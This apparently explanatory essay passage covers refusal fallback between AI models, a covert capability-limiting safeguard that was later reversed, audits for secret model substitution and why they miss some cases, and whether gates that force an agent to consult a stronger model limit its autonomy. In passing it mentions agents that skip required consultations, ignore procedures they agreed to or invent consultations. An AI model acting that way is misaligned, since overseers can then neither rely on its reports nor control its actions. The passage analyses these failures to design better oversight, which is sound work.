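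The API doesn't switch models by default. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a successful response with the stop reason `refusal` and usually a category such as `cyber`. To have Opus 4.8 answer instead, the developer must add a `fallbacks` setting to each request. Leaving this setting out is safer for a mandatory consultation, because no other model then answers after a refusal, and the payment gate can block the edit or ask a person.

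If the developer does allow fallbacks, the response shows which model answered, but not always in the same way:

| What happened | `model` field | `fallback` block in the content | `fallback_message` in the usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered | Fable 5 | No | No |
| Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered | Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| An earlier turn fell back, so this one went straight to Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | No | Yes |

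The last row describes sticky routing. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends its later requests directly to the fallback model. A program that checks only for the `fallback` block would wrongly attribute these answers to Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage data on every turn.

Streaming, in which the API sends the answer piece by piece, can also cause a harness to log the wrong model. Fable 5, the stronger model, may begin an answer before a classifier stops it, and Opus 4.8 then continues from the partial text. The model name at the start of the stream is still Fable 5. If Fable 5 writes the analysis of the refund edit and Opus 4.8 writes the verdict, a harness that logs only the first model name attributes both to Fable 5. Without streaming, the API discards the partial text and Opus 4.8 answers without it.

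Anthropic's June pages also differ on what the stream contains when a switch happens before any text arrives. According to the launch-day guide, there is no fallback event, but the documentation lists a `fallback` block as the first piece of content. A program that reads the final usage data isn't affected by the discrepancy.

An application with several agents has to check each agent's model separately, because a refusal switches only the agent that received it to another model. The main agent can stay on Fable 5 while a subagent reviewing payment code falls back to Opus 4.8.

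*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for agents. On the tasks that safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of switching models. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that roughly 15% of the tasks were diverted, too many for a developer to treat fallback as rare on that kind of work.

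### The safeguard that users couldn't see

At launch, Fable 5 had another safeguard, which didn't switch models. It applied to requests about developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. The original system card, a safety document, stated that users would not see this safeguard. According to the passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective. Anthropic could do this by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, or adding a small set of specially trained weights.

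Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, which was unlikely to include a question about refunds. But a developer who checked the model name would presumably not have detected the problem. Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answer, so the `model` field would have contained the right name even though the developer wasn't getting the model's full ability.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that critics argued a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Some were AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. On 10 June, the day after the launch, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

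In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison reproduces Anthropic's explanation for making the safeguard invisible. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer, while an invisible one could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal.

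The change also appears in Anthropic's documents. An 11 June changelog entry in the *System Card* (2026) records that an earlier version described the initial safeguard, and the June documentation lists `frontier_llm` as a refusal category. These users still don't get Fable 5's answer under the new policy, but a program can now detect the refusal.

By September 2026, Anthropic had added a `default` setting that chooses the fallback model according to the type of refusal. According to the help page, the fallback is Claude Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 now also have classifiers that can refuse requests, so a consultation with Opus 5.5 in the web shop can end in a refusal.

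### Why secret substitution is hard to detect

A provider that resells access to models or hosts open ones could secretly use a cheaper model and still put the advertised model's name in its response. A developer who doesn't trust that name has to look for evidence in the answers themselves.

Cai and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis test. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model gives the answer y to the prompt x, and P_actual(y | x) the same probability for the service. The test compares two hypotheses:

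- H0, the provider is honest: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x in the range being tested.
- H1, the provider substitutes: the two probabilities differ for some of those prompts.

The test has to work from a limited number of answers. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest provider, and its power is the chance that it catches a dishonest one. Cai and colleagues found serious weaknesses in several methods that use only text:

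- **Recognising a model's style.** They trained programs to distinguish models from compressed versions of the same models, which are cheaper to run. Accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Earlier work had reached about 98% for unrelated models and 80% for larger and smaller models of one family.
- **Comparing samples of answers.** A statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy measures how much two collections of text differ. When a compressed model wrote 20% of the answers, the test detected it about as rarely as it flagged an honest provider.
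- **Running benchmarks.** Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and a compressed version scored 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the advertised model.
- **Looking for identical answers.** Even when models always chose the most likely next token, the answers from API services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

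Log-probabilities give a stronger signal. They record the probability the model assigned to each token, and they change noticeably if the provider alters the model. But the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model for comparison, and the provider has to disclose the values. The researchers' March 2025 survey found that Anthropic didn't disclose them. Differences in hardware and software can also shift the values slightly even if the model hasn't changed.

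### How API-TAIL works

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) tries to detect a provider that replaces only some of its answers. Honest providers also differ from one another because they use different settings and often add their own instructions to prompts. One important setting is temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. A test that doesn't account for these differences will either flag honest providers or be too loose to catch dishonest ones.

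API-TAIL relies on a difference between the two cases. A changed setting tends to affect all answers a little, while substitution adds individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. An audit has four steps:

1. The auditor sends the service 200 ordinary prompts and collects one answer to each.
2. A local copy of the advertised model calculates how surprising each answer is.
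3. A program finds the temperature at which the answers as a whole look most typical of the advertised model, which removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
4. The program counts the answers that still look very surprising and flags the service if there are too many.

The score for each answer is

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model assigns to it, and an answer's surprise is the sum over its tokens. Suppose an answer has a surprise of 48, and the expected value under the advertised model is 27, with a standard deviation of 6. Its score is (48 − 27) / 6, or 3.5. API-TAIL counts every answer with a score above 3.

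To decide how many are too many, the researchers ran the advertised model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, they found the count that an honest service would exceed at most 5% of the time, and they used the highest count as the limit. The limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

They then tested 26 ordinary services that hosted Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it and were presumed honest. The highest false-alarm rate for any of them was 6.9%, and most were far lower. To measure power, the researchers mixed real answers from substitute models into answers from the advertised one. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests caught a provider that replaced 10% of its answers:

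| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, hosted by its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
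| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

API-TAIL's power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings. Two older kinds of audit, adapted to allow for the same range of legitimate configurations, detected nothing at this rate on short answers. Each API-TAIL audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

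The exceptions all involve the previous release of the advertised model, which is the closest substitute. With longer answers, detection also depended heavily on who hosted that release. When the answers came from the developer's platform, API-TAIL caught at most 7% of cases, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. A provider that keeps serving the previous release without disclosing it could therefore pass the test.

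A flag from API-TAIL doesn't prove that a service substituted another model. One service openly added its own system prompt, so the researchers didn't count it among the 26 ordinary services. API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer answers. An auditor would have to rule out explanations like an added prompt before accusing a service of substitution.

The web shop can't use API-TAIL for Claude Opus 5.5, because the method needs the advertised model's weights and Anthropic doesn't publish them. The shop could use it to audit a service that hosts an open model. For a closed model, it could compare a reseller's answers with the developer's, but sample-comparison tests of this kind performed poorly here.

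### What an audit implies about one consultation

Suppose the shop uses an open model as its stronger model. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the provider uses a substitute model for 10% of the answers, and an 80% chance that the provider is honest. The chance that a substitute wrote any particular answer, such as the approval of the refund edit, is then 20% of 10%, or 2%.

The shop runs an audit with a power of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, which are API-TAIL's figures for longer answers with Qwen3.6-27B as the substitute from another provider. A dishonest provider passes 31% of the time and an honest one 99.8% of the time. If the provider passes, the chance that it is dishonest becomes

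(0.20 × 0.31) / (0.20 × 0.31 + 0.80 × 0.998) ≈ 7.2%

The same calculation for a flagged provider gives 98.9%:

| | Chance that the provider substitutes | Chance that a substitute wrote this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 20% | 2% |
| The provider passes | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| The audit flags the provider | 98.9% | 9.9% |

After an audit flags the provider, the shop can be almost certain that the provider sometimes substitutes another model, but the advertised model still probably wrote the approval of the refund edit. A larger audit wouldn't change this, because even if the shop knew that the provider replaced 10% of its answers, the chance that any one answer was replaced would be 10%.

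The risk grows with the number of consultations. If the provider sends a random 10% of calls to another model, the chance that the advertised model answers all of the next 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The shop should therefore stop using a flagged provider for mandatory consultations, although it can't tell which earlier answers were affected.

A provider can also stay below the limit by replacing only a few answers. If it replaces 1% of them, an audit of 200 requests will contain about two substitutes. API-TAIL allows at least five surprising answers, so the provider will usually pass even if both substitutes stand out. Over 1,000 consultations, about ten answers would still come from the wrong model.

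These calculations assume that every request has the same chance of reaching a substitute. But a provider might use a cheaper model only when its servers are busy, and an audit at a quiet hour would then miss the substitution. API-TAIL's ordinary prompts are harder to recognise as a test than benchmark questions, but they don't solve this timing problem.

The shop also can't judge the one answer it cares about by its surprise score alone. Some genuine answers score above 3, and a substitute's answer can look typical, since many models would write a sentence like "Yes, this edit is safe."

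### A hidden mark in the reasoning summary

Another method from October 2026 can test individual responses, but only if the provider helps. Some services show a short summary of a model's reasoning alongside its answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, put a hidden statistical mark in this summary. Their system, SUMMARK, works like this:

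1. Before the service goes live, an independent auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of tokens for each model.
2. The auditor trains a small add-on for each model that makes it use those tokens more often in its summaries.
3. The provider turns on the add-on when it writes a summary for a customer who requested that model.
4. The auditor later counts the chosen tokens in a summary and checks whether the number fits the model the provider claims to have used.

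Zhang and colleagues report that SUMMARK reliably detects a model of another family or size with few false alarms, while barely affecting the answers. The mark becomes less reliable if someone heavily rewrites the summary or tries to imitate the mark with another model.

SUMMARK's main weakness for a consultation is that it tests the summary, not the answer. If a provider generates them separately, the advertised model could write a correctly marked summary while a cheaper model writes the verdict on the refund edit. The provider also has to approve the auditor in advance and run the add-on under conditions that keep the secret material hidden. SUMMARK could suit a contract between a large customer and a willing provider, but the shop can't use it on its own to check an ordinary service.

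### Hardware attestation

Cai and colleagues consider trusted execution environments the most robust protection against secret model substitution. These are isolated parts of a processor that protect programs and data from outside interference. The hardware can record which software and model weights the provider loaded and sign that record. A customer can check the signed record, called an attestation, against the published fingerprint of the advertised model.

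The customer then trusts the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. Checking the weights directly also removes the need to identify a model statistically from its text, so it should detect even a compressed version.

The slowdown seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a small model, Llama 3 8B, on one NVIDIA H100 processor with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, the protected system produced about 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin an answer. With a single request, it produced 15% fewer tokens per second. The test doesn't show how much the protection would slow a much larger model spread across many processors.

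Getting the necessary cooperation is harder. The provider needs suitable hardware, such as NVIDIA's Hopper or Blackwell processors, and has to offer attestations to its customers. Outsiders need to be able to inspect the software that runs the model, and someone has to publish a trustworthy fingerprint of the weights. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of an open model, but customers of a closed model have to accept the developer's figure. They could use it to catch a dishonest reseller, but it offers less protection against the developer itself.

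An attestation made when a server starts also doesn't cover every answer the customer receives, because the provider could attest one server and send some requests to another. To certify the consultation about the refund edit, the protected environment would have to sign the question and the answer together, using a key that exists only inside it. The shop could store that signature in its receipt instead of the model name the provider reported.

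Inspectable software would also make it harder for a provider to secretly change prompts or adjust the model inside the protected environment, because doing so would require running different code. But attestation wouldn't have prevented Cursor's mistakes. If a harness requests the parent's model, the hardware will correctly certify that the parent's model answered, so the shop's gate still has to compare the certified model with the one the developer chose.

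## Whether an agent that must consult is still autonomous

With a gate on payment edits, the web shop's executor no longer decides whether to consult the stronger model. Companies often advertise agents as autonomous, and whether the executor still qualifies depends on the definition. The strictest scales reserve full autonomy for a system that performs every task without oversight or control. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, no agent in operation meets that standard, so it excludes the executor with or without the gate. Less demanding definitions can distinguish the two cases, but they differ on whether an executor with a gate is autonomous.

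### Who chooses the next step

Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (Schluntz and Zhang, 2024) probably has the most practical definition of an agent for a developer. It distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance determines the steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and chooses its tools. A program that always reads the refund function, asks the stronger model for a fix, applies it and runs the tests is a workflow. The shop's executor is an agent because it decides which files to open, what to try and when it has finished.

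A system can have some limits in code and still be an agent in Schluntz and Zhang's sense. They describe agents that pause at checkpoints for human feedback, and they note that developers commonly add stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of iterations. So although their guide uses the word "gate" under workflows, for a program that checks the output of one step before the next begins, adding a gate does not necessarily turn an agent into a workflow.

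In the earlier example with the overloaded model, the executor chose all seven of its calls, and the gate denied two. The executor still controls most of its work if every call counts equally, but the two denied calls were attempts to change payment code, which is the decision the shop cares about most.

### How much the developer leaves open

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999) examine how much a client leaves open when it gives a task to a contractor. In closed delegation, the client specifies every action, as in "replace line 40 with this line". In open delegation, it specifies less, perhaps only the result, as in "stop the double refunds". The contractor then has to make some decisions itself, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call discretion.

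The paper distinguishes three levels of autonomy. A contractor with executive autonomy only carries out a complete plan, one with planning autonomy chooses the plan, and one with goal autonomy can have goals of its own. The shop's executor has planning autonomy with or without the gate.

The gate takes away a smaller decision, which is whether the condition for consulting has been met. Falcone and Castelfranchi discuss instructions of the form "if it is the case, do x", which leave the contractor to judge when the condition holds. "Escalate when you are unsure" is one such instruction. "Consult before you edit a file in the payment folder" states the condition in full. Even a stated condition leaves some discretion if testing it takes judgement. If the rule covered "any change that affects payments", the executor would have to decide whether a change to the shipping code counts. A gate that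 checks file paths tests the condition itself, so the executor has no discretion about whether to consult.

In this theory, a contractor gives "critical help" when it achieves the result the client wanted but changes the plan. An executor does this when it fixes the refund bug correctly but skips the consultation because the fix is one line long. Falcone and Castelfranchi value such initiative because a client may know less about the task than the contractor does. But they also describe two ways it causes conflict, so the shop can object to the skipped call even when the fix is right. The change may upset a larger plan, for example if a reviewer needs the stronger model's answer before release. The contractor may also exceed the role the client gave it, even if its change does no harm.

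Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation, so an agent can only be autonomous from something or someone. He separates executive autonomy from motivational autonomy, which concerns the agent's goals. The gate can't reduce the executor's motivational autonomy much, because the shop already sets the executor's goal.

Castelfranchi also argues that an autonomous agent controls its own beliefs. Other agents can't change them with promises or threats, because the agent accepts only what it finds relevant and credible. The gate can force the executor to request an answer but not to believe it. But a language model may not have much of this independence. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that sycophancy and a bias towards following instructions can make an agent reluctant to challenge a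 request. An executor could accept a stronger model's bad advice for the same reasons, even if no rule required it to.

### Handing control back and forth

In research on adjustable autonomy, an agent's control changes with the situation. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe's *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* describes the Electric Elves, software agents from the early 2000s that helped a research group at the University of Southern California with its daily activities. Over several months, the agents decided thousands of times whether to act themselves or transfer control to a person. They used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model that weighs the possible results of each action by their probabilities. If a person didn't respond, an agent could transfer control again.

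The shop's executor could handle consultations in a similar way, handing the payment decision to the stronger model, turning to a person if no answer arrived within ten minutes, and working on something else if the person didn't respond either. Such an agent uses its autonomy partly to decide when to give up control. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) treats this ability as a mark of level 3 on its scale from 0 to 5. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) argue in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* that both the client and the agent can adjust the agent's autonomy. The client can restrict the agent, and the agent can restrict itself, for instance because it is less confident in its abilities than the client is.

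A gate removes this choice in the payment folder. The Electric Elves agents already calculated when to transfer control, but their users sometimes wanted to be sure that control would pass to them in particular circumstances. The shop has another reason to want this, since DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models often overestimate their own accuracy. An executor that doesn't detect its own lack of competence can't restrict itself on that basis.

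### The role left to the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They treat this as a design decision that is separate from capability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Their five levels take their names from the user's role:

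| Level | User's role | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer directs the work, and the executor helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The developer and the executor divide the work between them |
| 3 | Consultant | The executor leads and asks the developer for knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The executor asks the developer only in specified risky situations |
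| 5 | Observer | The developer can only watch |

Whether a gate on payment edits moves the executor from level 5 to level 4 depends on who answers. Feng and colleagues define a user as the person or AI that issues the initial request for an agent's services. In their example, a chatbot becomes the user of a medical agent when it asks for information. The executor likewise becomes the stronger model's user when it sends a question, so a mandatory consultation with that model leaves the executor's level unchanged, whereas asking a person during an outage lowers it. If the stronger model had started the executor as a subagent, it would be the executor's user, and consulting it would also lower the level.

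The gate does restrict what Feng and colleagues call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They distinguish agency from autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

Oddly, under this definition an executor could need Claude Opus 5.5's approval for every edit and still be at level 5, as long as the developer only watched. The level then describes the executor and the stronger model as a pair and is a poor measure of the executor itself.

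### Rules that an agent accepts for itself

Philosophers usually use "autonomy" to mean self-government. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows a law it gives itself, so following a rule is compatible with autonomy if the rule comes from the will itself. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), emphasises a person's capacity to reflect on their desires and either accept them or try to change them. Both are accounts of persons, and it is an open question whether either applies to a language model.

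Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) examines people who restrict their own later choices. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He can't move while they sing, but being tied up was his own decision. Similarly, an executor starting a long task could write a hook that blocks payment edits until the stronger model has answered, in case the instruction to consult later drops out of its context. The hook would bind the executor only if the executor couldn't delete it afterwards.

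The shop's gate has a different origin, because the developer installs it. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster revised his earlier treatment of constitutions as self-binding and stressed that the people who write them often bind others. The gate is likewise a precommitment by the shop, which might otherwise be tempted to release a quick fix, but for the executor it is an outside constraint. It could become the executor's own rule if the executor considered and endorsed it. The executor saying that it agrees would be poor evidence of endorsement, since the model in Shin's experiment agreed to a procedure and then ignored it.

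### Whether the gate reduces autonomy or makes room for it

The best argument that a gate reduces autonomy comes from the theory of delegation. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, a contractor's autonomy grows as the client specifies less, gives up more control and delegates more decisions. The gate reverses all three by adding a fixed step to the task, having the harness verify that step, and taking away the decision about whether the step is needed. It also blocks edits that the executor would have got right alone.

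An executor that must consult a stronger model still finds the cause of the bug, designs the fix and weighs the stronger model's answer. Similarly, a surgeon still exercises judgement when a hospital requires a second opinion before certain operations. This is a good reason to think the executor is still autonomous, although it has less discretion than before, as does the surgeon. The argument works only for a narrow gate. The AgentLTL gates required fixed sequences of calls, which left the models much less to decide.

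The opposite argument is that the gate lets the executor work more autonomously than it could without one. Suppose the executor handles 50 maintenance tasks a night, two of which involve payment code. If the shop relies only on an instruction to consult, a cautious developer has to watch all 50 or take away the executor's editing tool. With the gate, the executor can work unattended and consult on the two. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) makes the general point that an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by providing powers and resources. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues, likewise pairs higher autonomy with stricter controls.

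But an agent can work unattended without deciding much, as a driverless train may do all day. The gate gives the executor more independence from the developer but no more discretion, and that independence disappears if the developer keeps watching all 50 tasks. Falcone and Castelfranchi also mention autonomy as self-sufficiency. The executor loses some of this, because it can't finish a payment task while the stronger model is unavailable.

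Both arguments are right, but about different kinds of autonomy. The shop takes away the executor's discretion over one decision that executors often make badly, and in return the executor can work unsupervised for longer. This trade works well for payment code, where mistakes are expensive and a program can easily test the condition. It works less well when nobody can tell in advance which steps are risky. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that fixed verification procedures suit stable environments, while very uncertain ones need escalation as problems arise.

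### Consulting and obeying

An executor can follow a rule to consult a stronger model and still reject its answer. *Delegation as a communicative act* distinguishes delegation an agent may refuse, which resembles a request, from delegation it can't refuse, which resembles an order. The shop orders the executor to consult, but the stronger model's answer is only advice.

For coding tasks with the advisor tool, Anthropic suggests prompting the executor to give the advice "serious weight", but to adapt if a step fails in practice or a primary source contradicts a specific claim. Passing its own test isn't enough reason for the executor to depart from the advice, because the test may not check what the advice is about. If its findings conflict with the advice, the executor should call the advisor again, describe the conflict and ask which constraint settles it, rather than silently switch to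 the advisor's view.

Suppose the stronger model recommends giving each refund a unique key so that the payment provider ignores repeats. The executor then finds in the provider's documentation that keys expire after 24 hours, but the shop's retry job may run three days later. This contradicts the advice, so the executor should present the evidence in a second call. Finding only that the tests pass without a key would not justify a second call, because the tests may never repeat a refund.

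Letting the executor reject advice improves the results only if it corrects more edits than it spoils. Suppose the advice is right for 90 of 100 edits, and the executor recognises five of the ten wrong answers and finds the right fix each time. If it also spoils three edits by rejecting good advice, 92 edits are right, two more than if it had always followed the advice. If it spoils nine, only 86 are right. Requiring evidence before the executor departs from the advice should reduce the number of spoiled edits, but Anthropic's published results don't isolate the effect of this guidance.

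The design of a gate can turn a duty to consult into a stricter duty:

| The gate allows the edit if | The executor's duty | Who decides if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger model has answered | To consult | The executor |
| The stronger model has answered, and the executor has recorded evidence for any departure | To consult and give reasons | The executor, but others can review its reasons |
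| The stronger model has approved this exact edit | To get permission | The stronger model, by refusing |
| The edit is identical to the one the stronger model wrote | To obey | The stronger model |

A gate that accepts only the verdict "approve" gives the stronger model a veto. If the stronger model overlooks the expiry date and keeps objecting, the executor can't make the correct edit. A person should therefore be able to settle a lasting disagreement.

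Tomašev and colleagues use the aviation term "authority gradient" for a gap in experience or authority that keeps a junior person from raising concerns. A veto steepens the gradient, but they still want it steeper for irreversible actions, such as financial trades, than for reversible ones. The shop could accordingly let the executor depart from advice while working on a separate branch, but require approval before release.

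### Reliable compliance without a gate

An executor without a gate might consult the stronger model in all of its first 1,000 payment tasks. It seems more autonomous than an executor that a gate forces to consult, because it could have skipped the call. But training may have made skipping very unlikely, and the trace would look the same whether or not it had. Elkoussy and Perez, for example, rewarded a small model for following procedures.

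In *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents*, Gomila and Amengual (2012) distinguish guaranteeing that an autonomous robot's behaviour stays within permitted limits from giving it the abilities it needs for moral interaction. They speak of full autonomy only in the second case. An executor that consults the stronger model every time may show only that it stays within the limits.

An agent trained to consult could still be autonomous, because people also learn many of their principles from others. Its behaviour in cases the rule doesn't cover is more informative. Suppose the rule requires consultation before any edit to the payment folder, and an edit to shipping code outside that folder can trigger refunds. An executor that has learned only the rule's wording would make the edit without consulting. One that consults anyway acts as if it understood the rule's purpose, although broader training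 could produce the same behaviour. An executor that uses more judgement about the rule's purpose may also follow its wording less reliably. For example, it might correct a spelling mistake in a payment file without consulting, which would break the rule.

For the shop, it matters more how much 1,000 consultations without a miss prove. An executor that skipped 0.3% of its calls at random would still have about a 5% chance of such a record (0.997^1000), so the record can't rule out a miss rate of about three in a thousand. It is also weak evidence about tasks in which someone has planted an instruction to skip the call.

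Tomašev and colleagues propose "graduated authority", which gives agents more freedom as they build a good record. Agents that have earned little trust face strict limits, such as caps on transaction values, while agents with a good reputation work with minimal intervention. But they also propose "safety floors", mandatory verification steps for certain kinds of task that agents can't skip to save time or money. They name financial transactions as an example, so a payment gate would count as a safety floor even for a very reliable executor.

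### Who answers for a skipped call

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in February 2026, proposes a framework for assigning responsibility when agents delegate to each other, but reports no experiments. It treats delegation as transferring authority and accountability along with the task, so someone has to be able to check the work.

Under the paper's principle of "contract-first decomposition", a delegator hands over a task only if it can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, it keeps splitting the task into smaller parts until it can verify each one. The shop could split the refund task into parts that each leave evidence a program can check: reproducing the bug in a test, getting an answer from the stronger model, and making a fix that passes the test.

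The paper describes four ways to verify work. The delegator can inspect the result, a trusted third party can audit it, the contractor can supply a cryptographic proof, or several agents can judge it and earn a reward for agreeing with the majority. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest stating the required evidence in the task description, so that agents that can't provide it decline the task. If the shop's task description required a signed receipt for the consultation, an agent that skipped the call would deliver incomplete work.

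Responsibility then follows the chain of delegation. Suppose the shop's main agent, A, gives the refund bug to the executor, B, which consults the stronger model, C:

1. B checks C's answer and obtains a signed attestation.
2. B finishes the edit and sends it to A with the attestation.
3. A checks B's work and uses the attestation to check that B verified C's part.

In this scheme, agents remain accountable when their subcontractors fail. If C gives bad advice, B answers to A and can seek compensation from C. If B skips the call, C has done nothing wrong, and B has no attestation to send. If A accepts the work without an attestation, A answers for that to whoever gave A the task.

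The first step doesn't fit escalation well, because B consults C when C knows more. B can check that an answer exists and that the tests pass, but it may not be able to judge the advice. The paper's remedy for a delegator without the necessary expertise is an outside auditor, which in the shop could be someone who reviews payment changes.

Long chains can also leave nobody clearly responsible. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. An executor that can't reach the stronger model would have to stop at such a point.

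The paper imagines agents that post deposits and have reputations to protect. The shop's executor has no money to lose, so people and companies have to answer for its omissions. It is reasonable to look first at who could have prevented the skipped or misdirected call, although contracts and the law may divide liability differently:

| What happened | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The shop relied on a prompt, and the executor skipped the call | Whoever chose an instruction for a step that had to happen every time |
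| The gate crashed and let the edit through | Whoever configured it to fail open |
| A developer switched off the gate to meet a deadline | That developer, and any manager who approved it |
| The executor invented a consultation, and a reviewer believed it | The reviewer, or whoever gave the reviewer no access to the trace |
| The provider secretly used a different model | The provider |

The model's developer might share responsibility in the first case if it had promised reliable compliance. But Anthropic tells developers that its models might not strictly follow written instructions.

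Someone who approves an agent's change can fairly answer for it only if they have enough time and information to judge it and the authority to refuse it. Otherwise, the responsibility stays with whoever designed the approval process. For example, if the stronger model is down and an employee has two minutes to approve 300 changed lines of payment code, the employee shouldn't be blamed for a mistake in it. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which people without meaningful control are there only to absorb liability. They add that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without proper checks.
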